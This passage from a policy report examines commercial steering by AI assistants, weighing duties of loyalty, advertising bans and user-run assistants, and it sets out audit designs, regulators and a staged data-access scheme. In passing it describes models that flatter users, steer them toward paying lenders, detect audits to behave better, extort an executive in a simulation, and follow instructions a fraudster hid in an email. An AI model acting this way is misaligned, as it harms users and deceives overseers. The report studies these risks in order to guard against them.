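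Technical standards haven't filled the gap. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is one of the main standards for connecting models to outside data and tools. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that neither it nor its main alternatives restrict the commercial use of data or impose any duty of loyalty.

### Would specific bans work better?

Pozen prefers clear prohibitions on certain ways of making money. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law along these lines, drafted for three American advocacy groups. It would forbid all chatbot providers from using conversations to target advertisements, much as Utah does for mental health chatbots. Providers would also be liable for injuries their chatbots cause, even if they took all reasonable care.

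Such rules are easier to follow and test than a general duty, but they cover only what their drafters foresaw. The model law defines an advertisement as something shown in exchange for payment or other value from the brand. If Joan's assistant steered her to the provider's own travel service, nobody would have paid for the suggestion, so the advertising ban probably wouldn't apply, but a duty of loyalty would. The ban also refers to chat logs, and it is unclear whether those include an email the assistant never mentioned.

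A third possibility is for Joan to run an assistant herself, with no provider earning money from advertising or commissions. The four sources of unwanted influence show how the options differ:

| Source of influence | Duty of loyalty | People-First Chatbot Bill | Joan's own assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider promotes its own service | Forbidden if it hurts her | Probably allowed | No provider to promote one |
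| A lender pays for placement | Forbidden if it distorts the advice | Forbidden if the chat determines the offer | No provider to pay |
| The model learned to flatter | The provider must look for it and correct it | Covered only by general safety checks and liability | Unchanged, with nobody obliged to fix it |
| A fraudster hides instructions in an email | The provider must take reasonable care | The provider must have a security programme and may be liable for injury | Joan has to protect herself |

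The bans should come first because they can stop the most predictable abuses without a long argument about what loyalty means. A duty of loyalty is worth adding to cover the provider's own services and any commercial arrangements that nobody has thought of yet.

Letting users own their assistant does the most to remove the commercial conflict, and some people want that kind of control. In Xu and colleagues' focus groups on privacy assistants, participants thought open-source code that a community could check would increase trust, and potential users wanted a switch for deleting their data quickly. But even when users own the assistant, someone else has trained the model, and sellers can write their web pages to influence it. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe OpenClaw, the best-known open-source agent, as designed without safety or security guardrails.

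Legal protection is also weaker for people who run their own models. Lange excludes these models from his theory. Warner's June draft would treat someone who runs her own agent as its provider, so Joan would have to register with the FTC before her assistant could use a large platform's interface for agents, and she alone would be answerable for its loyalty to her.

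## Who should check that the safeguards work?

A ban on steering or a duty of loyalty protects Joan only if someone can find out when her provider breaks it. She would struggle to do this herself. If her assistant puts a high-interest lender at the top of a list, she sees only that list and can't compare it with what the assistant would have told her neighbour. She also can't see the provider's system prompt, its advertising accounts or any record of what the assistant retrieved.

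Repeating a question doesn't help users detect steering much, because product advice varies even when the system knows nothing about them. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above some search results), three times each, without logging in to the chatbots. When they repeated a question to ChatGPT, only 17.8% of the products named across two answers appeared in both. The true overlap is slightly higher, because they counted names such as "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, one odd recommendation is almost no evidence of steering, and an auditor needs hundreds of answers to detect it.

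### What an auditor would need

Outsiders can already learn a good deal about AI assistants by testing them with invented users. Researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University ran 325,000 tests on 13 models with fictional profiles. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights to wealthy profiles that cost an average of $198 more than those it recommended to low-income ones, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). In black-box audits like this one, researchers change the inputs and record the outputs. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that auditors usually see little of the system, struggle to build a representative sample of users, and may draw biased conclusions.

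They may also test the wrong product. Many researchers use an API, a connection meant for software developers, because it is easier to control than a website. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT's website and its API moments apart, on average only 12% of the web domains displayed were common to both, and in 61% of cases none were. Some of the gap may come from different models, since the website doesn't show logged-out users which model is answering. Whatever the cause, auditors have to test the version Joan uses to find out what she sees.

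For a full audit, the provider would have to supply or permit five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it could show about Joan's loan offer |
|---|---|
| Test accounts with invented inboxes | Whether the lender appears more often when the inbox contains a bank's refusal |
| Every version of the system prompt, with dates | Whether the provider told the assistant to encourage borrowing |
| Advertising and commission records | Which lenders bid, what they paid, and whether the refusal raised their relevance scores |
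| A log of the data behind each answer | Whether the assistant had opened the bank's email before it mentioned the lender |
| Training records | Whether the provider rewarded answers that led to loans |

Auditors need the provider's permission to use test accounts because terms of service often restrict fake accounts and automated use. The log records what the model received, which may differ from what changed the answer. In the shopping study, ChatGPT's API retrieved about 37 web pages per question and cited about three, and the researchers couldn't tell what the uncited pages had contributed. To learn whether the bank's email mattered, an auditor would have to remove it and ask again.

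### An audit of answer independence

As it expanded its advertising, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT's answers "remain independent and unbiased". An auditor with a provider's cooperation could test such a promise in five steps:

1. Create accounts with the same inbox, settings, location and subscription plan.
2. Have the provider turn advertising on for a random half and off for the rest, without telling the people who will grade the answers which is which.
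3. Write down in advance which companies are advertising. A recommendation for any of them counts as "sponsored" in both groups, because an honest assistant will sometimes recommend an advertiser anyway.
4. Put the same questions to both groups over the same days, each in a new chat.
5. Compare the share of answers that recommend a listed company.

Suppose that share is 20% with advertising off, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 25%. The number of conversations needed in each group is

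n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The value z₁ = 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. So

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05²

n = 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

The whole audit takes about 2,180 conversations. If a person spends three minutes on each one, grading them all takes 109 hours, which any large provider could manage.

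A provider could still overstate what passing the audit shows. If the result were exactly 20% in both groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −3.4 to +3.4 points. The provider could truthfully announce that the audit had found no effect even if advertising had added three points. Auditors should therefore publish the largest effect they couldn't rule out.

### What would defeat the test

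The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent. If the auditor runs ten conversations on each of 109 accounts, those on the same account will tend to be similar because they share an inbox. The standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per account and ρ measures how similar they are. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.05, each group needs about 1,580 conversations. Asking one question 1,090 times would be worse, because the results would apply only to that question.

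Averages can also hide steering that affects only a few people. Suppose advertising raises the rate of sponsored recommendations from 20% to 60% for one user in 50 and changes nothing for the rest. The overall rate rises only to 20.8%, and detecting that would take about 40,000 conversations in each group. If the auditor correctly guessed which kind of user was affected and tested only invented users of that kind, about 20 conversations in each group would be enough.

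Turning advertising off may not remove its influence. If the provider has trained its model on which answers lead to purchases and uses that model for the groups with and without ads, both will be equally biased and the test will find no difference. Only the training records, or a comparison with a model trained differently, could expose this bias. An auditor working without the provider could compare ChatGPT's free plan with the version that has no ads and a lower message limit, but any difference besides the ads might cause a false alarm.

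The provider might also recognise the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. Auditors could let their accounts build up a history before testing and keep some of them secret from the provider. They should word questions as ordinary people do. Maier and colleagues nearly eliminated sponsored flights by asking for a neutral table and the cheapest option, so an auditor who asked that way could pass an assistant that steers users who don't.

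An audit that defined advertising narrowly would miss more. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes an audit of TikTok using six invented accounts. It points out that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans profiling minors for formal ads but not for video creators' promotions, whether disclosed or not. An audit of Joan's assistant that counted only labelled ads would similarly miss a lender's referral fee.

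### What 91 invented users saw

The best outside evidence on real advertising in an assistant comes from a study that examined the ads but not the assistant's answers. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) looks at who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. The underlying study, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, written with Ro Encarnación, appeared in August. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the researchers created 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. They collected 3,602 ads by 191 advertisers from 335 prompts and more than 127,000 conversations.

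That is roughly three ads per hundred conversations, but the rate depends heavily on the questions asked. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite the same study as finding ads in 10% to 14% of sessions about product recommendations. SE Ranking, a marketing software company, found ads on 25.94% of more than 50,000 commercial prompts, according to Search Engine Land's *Study: ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts*. An auditor could therefore make advertising look rare or common by choosing which questions to ask.

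Lower-income accounts were more likely to get ads. The odds ratio was 0.98 for every extra $1,000 of median household income, which sounds negligible but compounds. Over a gap of $50,000 it becomes

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so if 4% of a poorer account's conversations contained an ad, the figure for the richer account would be about 1.5%. Rounding matters here, because an unrounded ratio anywhere between 0.975 and 0.985 would give a result from 0.28 to 0.47. Income also differed only between accounts, so the strength of this finding depends more on the 91 accounts than on the 127,000 conversations. The researchers found no significant link with race, but warned that their sample was too small to settle the question.

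The study of ads in ChatGPT couldn't determine why accounts representing poorer neighbourhoods got more ads. The simulated users may have had different conversations, advertisers may have targeted certain groups, or the ad system may have assigned some audiences a higher value. Records of the auction that selects each ad would help to separate these explanations. The ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's replies, which is reassuring about the layout but doesn't show that the replies were unaffected. Because the accounts represented neighbourhoods rather than individuals, the study can't show what effect a bank's refusal in a connected inbox would have.

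### Who could do the checking?

Several kinds of people could run or use such audits, with very different powers:

| Checker | Can it see private records? | Can it stop the steering? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own reviewers | Yes | Only if managers agree |
| Data protection agencies | On demand | Yes, if it uses personal data |
| Consumer agencies | On demand | Yes, usually after a long case |
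| EU AI Office | On demand | It can order changes to a model or its withdrawal |
| Independent auditors | Yes, if the law or a contract requires it | No |
| Outside researchers | Only what regulators or providers release | No |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever their job shows them | No |
| App stores | Rarely | Yes, by removing the app |

Internal reviewers can act before release, but they work for the company whose income is at stake. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the company's review failed before the update that made ChatGPT flatter people. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard tests and a small user trial looked good. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

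European data protection agencies can demand documents, inspect a company's systems and order it to stop using data. Providers must also assess high-risk uses before they begin. But an assistant that steers all users the same way may not use personal data to do so, and a single agency, Ireland's, handles much of the work on Google, Meta and OpenAI because their European bases are there. Consumer agencies have a broader remit over selling, and America's FTC can compel companies to answer questions, as it did in its chatbot inquiry. But consumer agencies can miss steering that people haven't noticed, because their investigations often start from complaints.

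The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, has had enforcement powers over their providers since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself and, under Article 75 of the AI Act, supervise an assistant when the same company makes both the assistant and the model, as with Gemini and ChatGPT. These powers make it a suitable body to receive audit results, although its work on models concentrates on large-scale risks.

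Independent audits will soon be compulsory for ChatGPT in Europe. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the DSA, a status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has four months to comply, according to Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts the deadline at the end of December, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts it in January 2027.

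OpenAI will then have to assess systemic risks, including risks to people buying things online, and pay for an independent audit every year. It will also have to publish an archive of its ads showing who paid for them and the main targeting criteria. Friedler and colleagues could have used such an archive to check whether advertisers were aiming at poorer users. It wouldn't include the system's relevance scores or commissions paid outside of ads.

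The provider chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The DSA forbids fees that depend on the audit's result and excludes firms that have recently sold the provider related services. Outside researchers are a useful check on these auditors. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, but the provider can ask to change the request to protect trade secrets or security.

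Whistleblowers may be the only source of information about what a company rewarded its AI model for in training. An EU directive protects workers who report breaches of consumer law, data protection law and, now, the AI Act. California's frontier AI law protects workers who report catastrophic danger, and the state's general labour law protects those who report illegal conduct. An engineer who reported a lawful practice that cost each user £4 might have no protection under any of these laws.

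App stores can act much faster than a court. Since November 2025, Apple has required apps to get explicit permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. Google's policy for outside developers goes further and forbids them to use people's Gmail data for advertising. Google's own Search has no such restriction for people who have connected Gmail to it. Store reviewers look mainly at how an app handles data and have no good way to check its advice.

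In the most promising arrangement, auditors with full access would run the tests and send the results to a regulator that can order changes. Researchers with secret accounts would check whether the auditors had missed anything.

### Do the frontier safety rules cover everyday manipulation?

AI companies and lawmakers have also written rules for frontier models, the most capable ones. Most of these rules deal with disasters, and they treat manipulation very differently.

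The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to addressing Joan's problem. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, though Meta refused. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that providers of the most powerful models must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The description includes personalised targeting and influence that people can't reasonably detect, but it concerns distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It might therefore cover an assistant that steers 10 million users, but not one badly timed loan. Providers also set their own thresholds for acceptable risk.

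Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets capability levels at which the company must consider stronger safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. A model well below that level could still manipulate a user into taking out an expensive loan.

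OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from 2023, tracked it as a category of risk, but the April 2025 version left it to other policies, such as the Model Spec and limits on political campaigning. The 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Leaving out everyday persuasion makes sense by this standard, but it means a model can pass the company's main safety review without anyone having measured how well it persuades people.

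California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Extortion by a model without meaningful human oversight is one of those kinds, and it is roughly what happened in the simulation of the executive's affair, but the law covers it only at that scale. The £40 million that 10 million users might lose to steering is far below the threshold, and millions of small losses aren't a single incident.

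New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach and take effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Those audits may train people who could later examine assistants, but checking a company's plans for a catastrophe won't reveal whether commissions influence its assistant's travel advice.

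The same gap affects incident reporting. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will allow 72 hours. The EU code calls for reports of serious harm to someone's health, or breaches of fundamental rights, within 15 days. These rules all depend on someone noticing that something has happened. The complaints about Instinct became public because the people affected noticed an email or a summary they hadn't expected. For steering, the useful trigger for a report would be a failed test. A provider would have to report that commissions or a sensitive fact had shifted its assistant's advice by more than a set margin, even if it knew of no victim, much as pilots report near misses.

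### Wider access for stronger evidence

Regulators could use access to personal data as the incentive for testing. At present a provider can connect an assistant to a whole inbox first and look for problems later, and the law on exploiting vulnerable people even gives it a reason not to look. A staged scheme would reverse this:

| Stage | What the assistant may use | Evidence required first |
|---|---|---|
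| 1 | What the user types | The provider's own published tests for sycophancy and hidden promotion |
| 2 | One connected app, read-only, for one task | Tests with invented inboxes; proof that disconnecting also deletes stored copies |
| 3 | Several connected apps and long-term memory | An outside audit that includes users in debt, illness and grief; logs of the data behind each answer |
| 4 | The power to send, buy or sign, or any offer that earns the provider money | An audit of answer independence; continuing spot checks; a duty to report failed tests |

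The provider would have to show that the extra data does little harm, which is harder than running a test that finds no harm. Suppose 5% of the assistant's answers are bad without access to the inbox, and stage 3 requires evidence that access adds less than 2 percentage points. If access makes no difference, the provider needs about 1,900 conversations with it and 1,900 without to have an 80% chance of showing that the increase is below 2 points. A test that is too small would leave the assistant at stage 2, so the provider would gain nothing by testing less.

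Each new stage would begin with a small share of users. A major change to the model, the system prompt or the way the assistant earns money would require new tests, and a serious failure would send the assistant back a stage. At stage 2, the assistant could already plan Joan's weekend from her hotel and airline emails. A real drawback of the scheme is that she would have to wait longer for an assistant that could detect the clash with her father's treatment.

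Cost is a fairly weak objection for large companies, since even the bigger test takes about 190 hours to grade at three minutes an answer. Building realistic inboxes and repeating the tests for every update would cost more. Providers change their models often, so a regulator would have to accept a short automated test for minor updates and save the full audit for major ones.

Protecting privacy is harder, because a log that explains the assistant's answers to Joan is also a record of her debts and her father's illness. The log could store a reference to each message and a category such as "finance" instead of the text. The provider could encrypt it with a key that only Joan has, and she could open it if she complained. Auditors would mostly use invented inboxes. Where they need real conversations, sealed servers could run the analysis and release only totals. *When your AI knows you better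 than anyone*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, calls for companies to publish how often conversation histories are accessed internally. That count should include access by auditors.

Small firms would find the scheme hardest, but the number of users and the amount of data those users connect would be a better basis than revenue for exempting firms from audits. California and New York apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold suits the risk of a catastrophe better than the risk to Joan, because a company with ten employees can read the same inbox as Google.

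A public body could reduce the burden by maintaining a shared collection of test inboxes and charging firms according to revenue. It could keep some of the inboxes secret so that nobody could train a model on them. A start-up that builds on a larger company's model could reuse some of that company's results, though it would still have to test the effects of its own system prompt and any commissions it earns. Until it could afford the outside audit, it could offer a stage 2 assistant that reads one app for one task.
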